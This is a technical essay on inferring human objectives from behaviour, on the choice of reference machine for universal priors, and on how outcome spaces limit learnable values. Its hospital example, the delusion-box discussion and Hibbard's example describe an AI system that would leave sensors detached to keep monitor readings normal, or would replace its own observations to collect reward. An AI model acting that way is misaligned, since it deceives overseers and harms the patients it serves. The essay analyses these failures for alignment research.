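Simplicity still seems to help when people judge each other's motives. Suppose someone often speaks about poverty but gives little, and only in public. Perhaps they care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each lapse, or perhaps they want to be admired. The second explanation is shorter, and many people would accept it for that reason. But both explanations assume the person pursues their aims fairly sensibly, so people are using simplicity to choose between objectives while holding the planner more or less fixed.

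### Other measures of simplicity

Counting running time as well as code length does not exclude the degenerate pairs under either of the two measures that Armstrong and Mindermann consider. One measure adds the running time to the code length, and the other adds its logarithm. The indifferent planner does not use its objective, so it runs about as fast as π. The greedy planner would otherwise have to run π once for every possible action, but they show that it can detect the objective of following π and run π directly.

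Counting only the objective's length would favour the zero objective, and counting only the planner's length would favour the greedy planner. One could instead require the two lengths to be similar, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. However, a new pair could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and objective in any proportion. Ruling out the three original pairs takes only a couple of bits, but similar pairs would remain, and a designer who kept excluding them would gradually specify the intended pair by hand.

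A more promising measure compares how hard an objective is to achieve with how hard it is to state. Roughly, a policy counts as aimed at an objective if any program that does at least as well on that objective must be much longer than the objective's description. A chess program could meet this test, because the rules of chess are short and a program that plays as well may have to be long. The objective of following π fails because stating it takes about as many bits as achieving it. The zero objective also fails, because every program does equally well on it. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant.

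But this test assumes that people are good at getting what they want. If a shorter program would save more patients than the nurse does, the nurse doesn't count as aiming at recovery. The assumption may be reasonable for skilled behaviour, but it is an assumption about planners, and simplicity alone doesn't justify it.

### Looking beyond the policy

People also talk about their values and mistakes. Someone may say "I should be exercising instead of watching television". To use this as evidence of how to divide their behaviour into values and mistakes, the learner needs to assume that people are often sincere and have some insight into themselves, because speaking is also behaviour and the indifferent planner produces the same sentence.

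One might instead examine how the person makes decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this situation the two objectives are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win.

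The two procedures can choose the same action, so the program's internals contain evidence that the action doesn't. However, the conclusion depends on the variable called "chance of winning" representing the chance of winning. A brain has no labelled variables, so anyone who interprets it must decide which patterns represent beliefs and which represent aims.

### What learners can do with assumptions about planners

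Methods that succeed in inferring objectives usually assume a lot about the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a standard case in which the learner knows that the person acts almost optimally, with a known pattern of randomness. The behaviour then determines the objective except for a quantity attached to each state, which is added to the reward when the person leaves the state and subtracted, with a discount, when they enter it. These additions and subtractions cancel along any path, so they don't affect what the person should do in that environment.

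That assumption fails if the person is still learning to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, but it also makes an assumption about how the person learns. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In the other, the person settles into a pattern of choice in which better actions are exponentially more likely. For each version, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the objective or shows that such guarantees are impossible.

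One can also fix the objective and infer the mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for simulated drivers who overlook some obstacles. It compares its approach with a method that assumes full attention and explains odd driving by an extra reward for crossing patches of ice. In one scenario, no such reward reproduced the inattentive driver's behaviour. The greedy planner could have reproduced it if its objective were to follow the driver's policy, but the comparison allowed only rewards for ice patches.

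*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer may be unable to tell which planner a person is using, even when there are only two candidates. A user repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates, and the observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, so options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time appear to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those higher rates would make each sequence of picks with the same probability, so an observer who doesn't know the true rates can only guess whether the user is biased.

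Intervening can help an observer distinguish some biased users from unbiased ones. If the observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the more confident they are, may keep picking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if this user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures distinguishes the two users with arbitrarily small error. Intervening can fail when the bias is fixed. For example, if a user sometimes mistakes successes for failures but never the reverse, a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased user.

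These experiments work because the observer starts with a short list of possible planners. They don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which already assumes that the learner knows how the person would respond to any intervention. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods in economics and machine learning, finds relatively little work on people who don't optimise. According to the survey, predictions about new situations depend on hard-to-verify assumptions, but can be accurate when those assumptions are approximately right.

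### Putting the assumptions into the language

Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative. They concern which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share many such assumptions. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. But we could only have learned this by interpreting other things he did or said, using some idea of how people usually pursue what they want.

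A designer could put such assumptions into the reference machine instead of stating them separately. In a language with built-in notions of belief, desire and common errors, the intended description of the nurse might be short. Perhaps the division into values and mistakes seems simple to us because we think in something like this language, but nobody knows how to write that language as a program.

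A neutral machine can't break the tie between (p, R) and (−p, −R). To favour (p, R) by 20 bits, a machine must have an F-complexity of at least 20. Negation can't lengthen the description of every pair, because negating twice restores the original. If adding the minus signs lengthens one pair by 20 bits, adding them to its negation must shorten that one by 20 bits. Breaking the tie therefore requires building into the machine an assumption about whether R or −R is the person's objective.

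A short rule may be enough to favour R over −R. Suppose the machine favours pairs in which people do better by their own objective than they would by choosing at random. If the three situations in the nurse example occur once each, the nurse scores 2 out of 3 under R, while random choice would score 1.5 on average. Under −R the nurse scores −2, compared with −1.5 for random choice, so the rule favours R. It also rejects −R_π and the zero objective. But R_π passes with 3 out of 3, because the nurse never makes a mistake under that objective. The machine would need a further rule to count the nurse's failure to call a doctor as a mistake.

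## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

To make a universal prior objective, a designer needs a natural reference machine, meaning one chosen by a principle rather than by the designer's preference. Most proposals for finding one come from people who want to predict data and only need a machine that predicts well. A value learner also needs sensible odds between objectives that predict the same data.

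### Letting machines imitate one another

It is hard to define what makes a machine rigged, even though rigged machines are easy to recognise. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a machine rigged so that a one-bit program outputs a particular string of a million coin tosses. This machine needs only one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are generally hard for other machines to imitate.

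To turn this into a measure, we can feed random bits to a universal machine one at a time. After reading a bit, the machine treats the remaining input exactly as some other machine would treat it from the start, so each bit takes us from one machine to another. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, we follow each with probability 1/2. If only one does, we follow that one. The chance of each move depends only on the current machine, so this random walk is a Markov process.

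The walk might settle down, so that in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time μ(U) at each machine U. These shares would form a stationary distribution, which satisfies

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U),

where P(V → U) is the probability of moving from V to U in one step. We could then average the priors of all universal machines with μ as the weights, and nobody would have to pick a machine.

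This would deal well with the machine V that gives "monitors read normal" ten short programs. The walk leaves V for the ordinary machine U after ten bits. To return, it would have to generate by chance an interpreter for V, which contains a description of the favoured objective. We would therefore expect V to have little influence on the average.

Unfortunately, Müller proves that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. Each Mᵢ is universal, because the right number of zeros leads to a machine that is. But a walk at Mᵢ moves on to the next one with probability 1 − 2^−i, so the chance that a walk from M₁ stays in the series for ever is at least

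1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

Every universal machine can turn into M₁, so walks keep moving into the series, and the long-run share of time they spend at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus that spreads slightly modified copies of itself.

### What survives for smaller classes

The method does work for some infinite classes of machines. In Müller's example, we choose a machine U and a word, such as a particular string of ten bits, and alter every machine so that it resets and behaves like U whenever the word appears in its input. Random input is bound to contain the word eventually, so the walk keeps returning to the altered version of U. There is therefore a stationary distribution, which gives that machine a probability of at least 2^−10. However, the distribution depends on which U and which word we choose.

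Averaging over such a class removes some arbitrary preferences. If the class contains, for every machine, a copy with all its output bits flipped, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. Suppose that each output string stands for an objective, and that the class contains, for every machine, a copy that swaps the outputs "patients recover" and "monitors read normal". These two objectives then get the same probability. We can't treat every pair this way, because if such swaps can turn an objective into infinitely many others, all of them must have the same probability, which has to be zero. The designer must therefore decide which swaps to allow, and therefore which objectives start out equal.

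Renaming outputs also prevents any class of machines from being uniquely natural. If we rename the outputs of every machine in a class in the same computable way, the machines imitate one another as before, so the renamed class also has a stationary distribution, with the same probabilities attached to the new names. Müller concludes that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence", by this method or any similar one. Physicists face the same ambiguity when they encode the state of a gas as a string, because they can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities.

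The theorems apply to random walks of this type, and the argument for the wider conclusion is informal. The conclusion seems right for any criterion that depends only on how machines imitate one another, since no such criterion can distinguish a machine from its renamed copy. But a criterion could also use what the strings refer to. For example, swapping the names of recovery and normal readings matters a great deal to a patient, even though the pattern of imitation stays the same.

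### Requiring short compilers

A less ambitious approach starts from a machine that people trust and admits only machines with short compilers to and from it. A limit of ten bits in each direction would admit at most 2,047 machines, because the trusted machine has at most that many programs of ten bits or fewer. But the odds between two objectives could still change by a factor of 2^20, which is as large as U's preference for "monitors read normal" over "patients recover". One admitted machine might give even odds, and another might favour the monitors by 2^40. A limit this strict would probably also exclude almost every ordinary programming language, since interpreters between such languages seem to take thousands of bits.

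The requirement moves the choice to the trusted machine, and agreement among machines can't show that this machine deserves trust. Suppose a group of machines has short compilers between every pair, in both directions, and most of the machines favour recovery over normal readings. If we swap the names of these two objectives in all the machines' outputs, every compiler keeps its length, but most of the machines now favour normal readings. A designer who started in either group could check dozens of neighbouring machines and find that they all agreed.

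### Averaging over machines

If no single machine is natural, a designer might put a prior on the machines themselves. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies this arrangement as an ideal model of learning from a dataset. A hyperprior H gives each universal machine Uᵢ a weight, and the probability of a string x is the weighted average

P_H(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) · P_Uᵢ(x),

where P_Uᵢ is the prior that Uᵢ defines. When x arrives, each machine's weight is multiplied by the probability that the machine gave to x, so machines that predict well gain influence.

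Young's main theorem shows that this adds no new priors. Take any list of hypotheses that includes every universal mixture and whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The universal mixtures are exactly the weighted averages over this list whose weights are positive, sum to at most 1 and can also be approximated from below. So an average of this kind over all universal machines is always the prior of some single universal machine, and the prior of any universal machine is such an average. The same holds if the hyperprior also includes non-universal machines.

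Young also bounds the error. For any dataset, the total loss of the average exceeds that of the true source by less than −log₂ H(source) bits, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the data. If the source has weight 2^−50, the excess is less than 50 bits however large the dataset is. For 10,000 sequences, that is less than 0.005 bits per sequence. Young adds, without proof, that the expected excess on each new sequence also shrinks to zero.

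This is the usual guarantee about prediction, applied to a hyperprior over machines. Young says that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of reference machine. A designer could put 99% of the hyperprior on a rigged machine.

A hyperprior that seems neutral between machines can still strongly favor one objective. The machine U has code lengths of 100 bits for "monitors read normal" and 120 for "patients recover", and the unrigged V from the same comparison has 125 and 110. If each machine gets half the weight, the averaged prior weight is about 2^−101 for the monitors, nearly all of it from U, and about 2^−111 for recovery, nearly all of it from V. The odds are about a thousand to one for the monitors, because the average mostly reflects whichever machine has the shortest program for each objective. To make the odds even, the designer would have to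 give V about a thousand times as much weight as U. If the two objectives predict the same ratings and the two machines predict them equally well, no amount of data will change the odds between the objectives.

### How much freedom the definitions leave

Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing prior weights. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove that the priors defined by feeding coin flips to a universal machine are exactly the universal mixtures. To build a machine for given weights, they split each weight into powers of one half and reserve a program prefix for each part. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.625, for instance, gets a one-bit prefix and a three-bit prefix, since 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The same construction works for objectives when the prior counts every program. A designer who wants to give recovery a weight of 62.5% can therefore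 build a universal machine that produces this weight, and can truthfully cite the machine as its source.

Wood and colleagues also examine a looser definition, under which a prior is universal if, for each hypothesis in the class, it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This is enough for the usual guarantees about prediction. Every universal machine's prior meets this definition, but so do some priors that no universal machine defines. One example gives the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2 of being 0 and 1/2 of being 1, then continues like a universal prior. A universal machine's prior can't do this, because the machine always has some programs that print a string and then stop, so the prior must leave a little probability for there being no next bit.

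Bauwens and colleagues showed that the stricter definition of a good machine excludes nothing when applied to code lengths. It does exclude some priors, but the remaining priors can still favour any hypothesis by any finite amount, so the stricter definition does not limit bias.

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) proves that the fair coin in the definition of the universal prior can be replaced with any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Taken together, all the universal machines compatible with the new source yield exactly the same class of priors. People often defend the universal prior by saying that it treats all programs of the same length alike, or that it prefers shorter programs, but both statements depend on the coin being fair.

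Suppose the coin comes up 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten ones then has a probability of about 0.35, a program of ten zeros has a probability of one in ten billion, and the one-bit program 0 has a probability of 0.1. Programs of equal length are no longer equally likely, and a ten-bit program can be more likely than a one-bit program. Yet with a suitable machine, this coin can still produce any prior that a fair coin can. The preference for short programs is therefore one way of describing these priors, and it can't by itself justify choosing one of them over another.

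### Learning the machine from the environment

An agent might start with an arbitrary reference machine and improve it through experience. Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, treat Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as an instruction rather than a fact about the world. The razor can't be right on every machine, so they propose finding one on which it is, where both the environment and good policies should have short programs. The agent would look for programs that do well on its current machine, alter the machine to make such programs shorter, and repeat. This procedure generalises Expectation-Maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and adjusting a model to fit the estimates.

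People do something similar when they write software libraries for recurring tasks. But the agent must be able to tell which policies are good, and a value learner doesn't know this yet. If it scores policies by its current best guess about the objective, a learner that favours "monitors read normal" will find policies that keep the readings normal, shorten their programs, and probably come to favour that objective more.

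The learner could adapt its reference machine to the environment alone. A hospital's records contain far more monitor readings than statements about what anyone values, so a machine adapted to those records would describe readings concisely. It might also describe illnesses concisely, because illnesses explain the readings. This would shorten the description of the objective "patients recover" and so raise its prior, but only as a side effect of adapting the machine for good prediction.

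Learning the machine also needs a starting point. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the general problem with functions from the set {0, 1, ..., 18} to itself. Suppose an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Exactly 19^16 functions fit these observations, and 19^15 of them take 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. If we treat all the functions as equally likely, every value at 0 remains equally likely, even though most people would guess 0.

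The success of simple rules on earlier problems does not by itself justify favoring them on the next one, because Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to whole problems. After any number of solved problems, the sequences of problems that fit the record are divided equally among all possible next problems. A learner can therefore learn from experience which machine suits its world only if it already expects some sequences of problems more than others. That expectation comes from the starting machine, and whatever the data do not correct carries over to the learned machine.

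### Agreeing on a machine and sharing a library

People could also choose a machine by convention, as they chose the metre. This would make results reproducible, and if they chose before anyone had a particular objective in mind, nobody could rig the machine for that objective. But changing the unit multiplies all lengths by the same number, so it never alters which of two tables is longer, whereas changing the machine adds different numbers of bits to different objectives, so it can alter which of them is more probable. Agreeing on a machine gives no reason to think that the resulting odds are right.

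Rathmanner and Hutter recommend putting shared knowledge in front of the new data, which should make the choice of reference machine matter less. But we have to join the documents containing that knowledge in some order, and Young points out that the order can add information the documents don't contain, for example if someone has sorted them.

Ebtekar and colleagues instead give the machine an oracle, a second tape of background knowledge that programs may consult. In their example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out in full, giving a compressed file to someone with the right software, giving a download command to someone with internet access, or saying "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows where to find it. How short a description can be depends on what its recipient can access. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything an observer can access its information vantage point,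 and they propose to favour whatever is accessible from there instead of seeking absolute simplicity.

Their main theorem compares a universal predictor that can consult the oracle q with any rival predictor p. On any data x, the universal predictor's loss exceeds the rival's by at most

I(p : x given q) + a constant,

where I(p : x given q) is the number of bits that access to p's code would save in predicting x for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on the underlying machine. If a rival predicts next month's ratings with 300 bits less loss, its code must contain about 300 bits of information about those ratings that the library lacks, give or take the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing. If a better machine is available, the designer can put an interpreter for it in the library, where programs can find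 it by its address.

This is probably the best answer so far to the problem of choosing a machine for prediction. It claims only that nobody with the same knowledge could have done much better, not that the library is neutral. But the theorem compares losses on data. Two objectives that predict the same ratings incur the same loss, so the theorem doesn't determine the odds between them.

The library changes those odds. An address in a library of a million entries takes about 20 bits. If the library contained ready-made programs for both "patients recover" and "monitors read normal", neither would need much more than that, so their description lengths could not differ by hundreds of bits. But a real library mostly contains words, and the word "recovery" doesn't assign scores to outcomes. Each objective would also need a program that turns the relevant text into scores, and writing that program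 is much of the difficulty of value learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages. Such a library is useless because the directions to a book are as long as the book. But if someone puts *Hamlet* on an altar, the directions to it become short. Similarly, the choice of reference machine determines which objectives have short descriptions, and for an AI system, the engineer who builds it makes that choice.

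### Accepting only what every machine supports

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) lets the user pick any universal machine and then keep it, instead of singling one out. It uses universal priors in a theory of what an observer will see next, and counts as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine. On this view, nature determines only a set of acceptable priors, not exact probabilities, much as quantum theory determines probabilities but not outcomes.

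The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because by the invariance theorem the probabilities that two universal priors assign to any string differ by at most a fixed factor. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, contrast this with a fair coin and a slightly biased one. If the biased coin comes up heads 51% of the time, a run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as probable with it as with the fair coin, and the ratio keeps growing with longer runs. Because the ratio between universal priors is bounded, their disagreement matters less as strings get longer. McQueen and Müller therefore expect the shared predictions to concern mainly observers who already have a lot of information.

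One such prediction is that regularities persist. Suppose a computable test has returned "yes" at every step so far, and could always return it again. Müller proves that under every universal prior the probability of another "yes" approaches 1, and that the sum over all steps of the probability of a first "no" is finite. But the theorem applies equally to "the last bit is 1" and to "the last bit is 1 until step N, and 0 afterwards", so it doesn't determine which will hold at the next step.

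The rule also avoids the trouble with renaming, because a systematic change of encoding, such as exchanging zeros and ones, turns each prior into another but leaves the set of priors unchanged. This invariance is a drawback when the priors are over objectives. Exchanging the names of "patients recover" and "monitors read normal" also leaves the set of universal priors unchanged, so any statement about prior odds that holds for every machine must still hold after the exchange and can't favour either objective.

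Evidence supports some conclusions that hold on every reference machine. If it rules out an objective completely, it does so on every machine. If the true objective and a rival keep disagreeing about the ratings, the odds will eventually favour the true one on every machine. However, there is no upper limit on how much evidence this takes across all machines, because a machine's initial bias towards the rival can be arbitrarily large. When two objectives predict the same ratings, no ranking of them holds on every machine.

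Hardly any recommendations about what to do hold for every reference machine either. Suppose that the evidence has not ruled out some objective u*, and that one action scores better than another under it. We can choose a machine that gives u* so much weight that the first action has the higher average score. An action can therefore be best under every machine only if no remaining objective gives a different action a higher score. When a sensor comes loose, calling a doctor scores better under "patients recover" and waiting scores better under "monitors read normal", so neither action is best under every machine. A physicist can accept that a question has no determinate answer, but the hospital system has to choose an action, even if that action is waiting.

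A weaker rule, which admits only machines within 10 bits of a trusted one in both directions, might be useful. Any preference of more than 20 bits on the trusted machine then holds on all the admitted machines. The learner could act when all of them recommend the same action and otherwise ask a person. It would then treat small differences in code length as accidental, which they probably are. But someone must still choose the trusted machine, and a learner with a strict enough standard would ask about nearly everything.

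### A language of human concepts

A designer could build a library of human concepts, such as health, pain, fairness and friendship, into the reference machine for objectives, so that objectives people can easily name have short programs. Perhaps this machine doesn't need to be natural in the sense physicists would want.

The mechanics are simple. Suppose the library has 1,024 entries, each a finished program for an objective. The new machine reads a 0 followed by ten bits as the address of an entry, and after a 1 it runs the rest as U would. It is still universal, and no objective's program gets more than one bit longer. The odds nevertheless change enormously:

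| Library contains | "monitors read normal" | "patients recover" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 101 bits | 121 bits | 2^20 for the monitors |
| Recovery only | 101 bits | 11 bits | 2^90 for recovery |
| Normal readings only | 11 bits | 121 bits | 2^110 for the monitors |
| Both | 11 bits | 11 bits | Even |

The best argument for such a library is that it contains evidence about human values. Those values exist in the minds that produced human languages, and people tend to coin words for things they care about. If a language has a word for health and none for "health until next Tuesday", that is evidence about what its speakers care about, and a Bayesian should use it. Doing so also fits the advice of Ebtekar and colleagues to start from everything one knows, although they give it for prediction. The argument doesn't extend to the laws of physics, which don't depend on what people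 find easy to say, so there is no special reason to expect a language that makes "up" and "heavy" basic to describe them well.

A library could also be most useful where other evidence runs out. If the choice between recovery and normal readings depends on the prior, it seems better for the prior to reflect how people think than the instruction set of some minimal computer.

The main objection to using a library of familiar concepts is that having a short name doesn't make something good. Human languages have short words for revenge, obedience and fame, and in a hospital "the staff approve" is as easy to say as "the patient recovers". The library makes all of these likely candidates. It also doesn't help distinguish an objective from its opposite, since "illness" is about as short as "health". It may reduce the weight of bizarre objectives, but the most worrying alternatives to the true objective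 are often ordinary.

People also disagree about which concepts belong in the library. Languages and professions divide up the world differently, and a value that matters only to a small group may have no established name. In the example, an objective left out of the library starts about 90 bits or more behind one that is in it, and closing that gap would take over a hundred informative comparisons. A prior built from today's vocabulary would also penalize values that people have not yet put into words, just as a library built two centuries ago might well have had an entry for "honour" but none for "informed consent".

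Finally, each entry has to be a program, and a concept can be made precise in many ways. Different programs for "recovery" could give the same result for every ordinary patient but different results for someone who is kept alive by a ventilator and will never wake. Whoever writes the entry settles such cases in advance, perhaps without noticing. The designer could include several versions, but would then have to decide how many bits to assign to each.

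These objections show that a library of human concepts isn't neutral, but neither are the alternatives. A minimal machine also favors some objectives by many bits, for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. A language of human concepts is therefore a legitimate choice for objectives if its designers present it as a set of claims about what people probably value. Other people can then dispute the entries one by one, which is harder with the biases built into a machine chosen for its elegance. But the designers can no longer say that their prior assumes nothing about people, which was much of the appeal of a universal prior.

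## How the outcome space limits which objectives can be learned

A library of human concepts can shorten the program for "patients recover", but the program still has to work from a description of the outcome. If the patients' condition can't be inferred from that description, no program can determine whether they recover, whatever library it uses.

"Ontology" can mean either the vocabulary used to describe outcomes or the domain, which is the set of outcomes that an objective can score differently. Changing the vocabulary alters code lengths by a bounded amount, but changing the domain can remove an objective.

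### Vocabulary and domain

Suppose one hospital records temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. An objective written for Celsius records also works on Fahrenheit records if a short program first converts the numbers. As in the invariance theorem, the length of that program limits how much longer the objective's code can get. The extra bits may change the odds between objectives, but every objective keeps a positive weight.

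A third hospital records only whether each patient has a fever. Nobody can work out a temperature from "fever: yes". To put this formally, let f be the function that turns a detailed outcome x into the record f(x). An objective u on detailed outcomes can be expressed on the records if there is a function v such that

u(x) = v(f(x)) for every x.

There is no such v if even one pair of outcomes has the same record but different scores under u.

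A universal prior also needs v to be computable, so v can draw a distinction only if a program could compute it from what the space records. A heart trace has no label for a loose sensor, for example, but a program might detect one from the noise it causes. In that case only the vocabulary lacks the distinction, and adding it takes some bits. If a loose sensor can produce exactly the same trace as a healthy heart, the domain lacks the distinction and no number of bits will add it.

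*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) describes a similar relation between an embodied agent and an outside observer. The events that the agent can distinguish form a subalgebra of those that the observer can distinguish. This means that the observer can make every distinction the agent can, and that combining the agent's events with "and", "or" and "not" gives only events the agent can already distinguish. Under some mathematical assumptions, one can simplify the dynamics of the whole world without changing the process inside the agent. An agent may therefore be unable to tell from its own experience what its outcomes leave out.

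### Why the true objective gets zero weight

Suppose the hospital system's outcomes contain only the monitor reading, which is either "normal" or "alarm". A recovered patient and an ill patient with a loose sensor are then the same outcome. "Patients recover" gives the first patient 1 and the second 0, so no function on this space can express it, because a function gives each input only one value. Even a prior that includes every computable function on the space gives the true objective zero weight, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise it. This is true on every reference machine. The invariance theorem doesn't help because it compares the lengths of programs for the same objective, and no program can compute this objective from the monitor reading.

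The learner can nevertheless become very confident. Suppose raters can examine the patients directly, and that 95% of patients with normal readings are well and all patients with alarms are ill. In each comparison, a rater sees one patient with a normal reading and one with an alarm, and chooses the healthier one, or tosses a coin if both are ill. Raters so choose the patient with the normal reading 97.5% of the time. If the learner assumes that raters make mistakes 2.5% of the time, each comparison favours "normal readings are better" over the reverse by about 5 bits on average. After 20 comparisons the odds are about 2^100 to one, although neither objective is the true one.

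The learner can't solve this by asking better questions. A learner whose prior includes both "patients recover" and "monitors read normal" can tell them apart by asking about a patient with a loose sensor. If outcomes record only monitor readings, that question compares "normal" with "normal". Every objective on the space then scores the two options equally and predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either, so the answer doesn't change the odds between objectives. A designer might still notice the problem, because two raters who see the same pair would agree much more often than chance. But someone has to check for this agreement, because updating the odds won't reveal it.

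Good predictions don't help either, because a learner's beliefs and objectives can have different domains. The hospital system might infer from a nurse's notes that a patient is dying and still score only the reading. It would then have an incentive to leave the sensor detached, since reattaching it would change the reading from normal to alarm.

The best objective in this space gives each reading the average score of the patients who have it, which is 0.95 for "normal" and 0 for "alarm". These averages are right as long as sensors come loose at the usual rate. If the system detaches all the sensors, its predicted score will be 0.95 per patient even if only 60% of the patients are well.

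### What different spaces can tell apart

The proposals for value learners and their relatives use several outcome spaces, each of which makes some distinctions and misses others:

| Outcome space | Can distinguish | Can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards received | A reward of 1 from a reward of 0 | A recovered patient from a reward sensor stuck at 1 |
| Percept histories | A patient whose loose sensor a nurse reported from one with no such report | A well patient from an ill one if everything the agent did and observed is the same |
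| Environment states | A well patient from an ill one, whatever the agent observes | Anything the designer left out of the states, such as whether the patient consented |
| Variables in a learned model | The same, if the model has a variable for health | Anything the model doesn't represent |
| Descriptions of the whole world | Any two physically different worlds | Which of two identical patients is the one in question |

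How an objective combines its scores also matters. Reinforcement learning usually adds up discounted rewards, each of which depends only on the latest transition between states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares this method with 16 others by which policy rankings each can produce. The comparison covers policies that choose an action from the current state alone.

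Suppose an agent alternates between two wards and should use the same drug in both, either A or B. Let AB be the policy of using A in the first ward and B in the second. Because the rewards from the two wards add up,

value(AA) + value(BB) = value(AB) + value(BA),

so AA and BB can't both rank above AB and BA. Subramani and colleagues adapt an earlier proof about a ranking of this kind to show the limits of several methods. A function that scores the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, has no trouble with it, because it can give 1 to every trajectory with a single drug and 0 to the rest. A designer could also add the last drug used to the state and reward the agent for repeating it.

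Even functions on whole trajectories can't produce every ranking of policies. Suppose a hospital wants at least a 50% chance of recovery and doesn't care about anything above that. If recovery scores higher than failure, the average score keeps rising as the chance goes from 50% to 60%, and if they score the same, it never rises. Some rankings that put one goal strictly before another, such as any gain in safety before any gain in comfort, can't be represented by assigning a real number to each policy. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers to allow for differences in comfort, and if safety varies continuously, the number line can't hold that many separate intervals.

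More detailed outcomes would not remove these limits, which come from averaging scores and from using single numbers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that, at least over finitely many trajectories, preferences that no average of scores can represent break one or more of four axioms of rational choice. People disagree about whether a reasonable person could have such preferences.

### Histories that end

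In their extension of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter require objectives on percept histories to be continuous, meaning the scores still possible after the first n steps get arbitrarily close together as n grows. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

They also allow histories that end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after finitely many steps, so their probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, which the literature often calls death. The outcome space must then include finite histories, and the designer has to score them. One can instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious version of this interpretation, which considers every way of assigning the missing probability and uses the lowest expected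 score.

How the missing probability is interpreted can change which policy is better. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if nothing follows the end. If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only rewards in the outcome space, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Adding a reward of 0 to the space brings the risky policy back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives it.

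Objectives over percept histories also allow wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its own observations, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau devised to show how several kinds of agent would behave. Suppose the box gives a constant reward of 1 and honest work gives 0.8 on average. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, its expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most 0.8P + (1 − P) if it doesn't, so it prefers the box once P exceeds about 83%. A history also records the agent's actions, so an objective could penalise using the box, but someone would have to specify which actions count as using it.

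### Hidden states and learned models

Everitt and Hutter's objectives score states that the designer supplies, so they can depend on a patient's condition whether or not anyone observes it. Hibbard instead has the agent learn a model of its environment and computes the objective from that model's variables.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on/off variables and the agent observes two of them. The observations usually repeat a seven-step cycle. Two variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable. Its objective is 1 when its action matches this hidden variable and 0 otherwise. The agent could overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't. The cycle goes wrong in 1% of steps, so the agent would guess the hidden variable less accurately if it stopped observing the environment. Hibbard points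 out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would not have this reason to keep observing.

The objective in this scheme is still, in a sense, a function of the history. Since the agent can't see the hidden variables z, it scores a history h by the average

U(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z),

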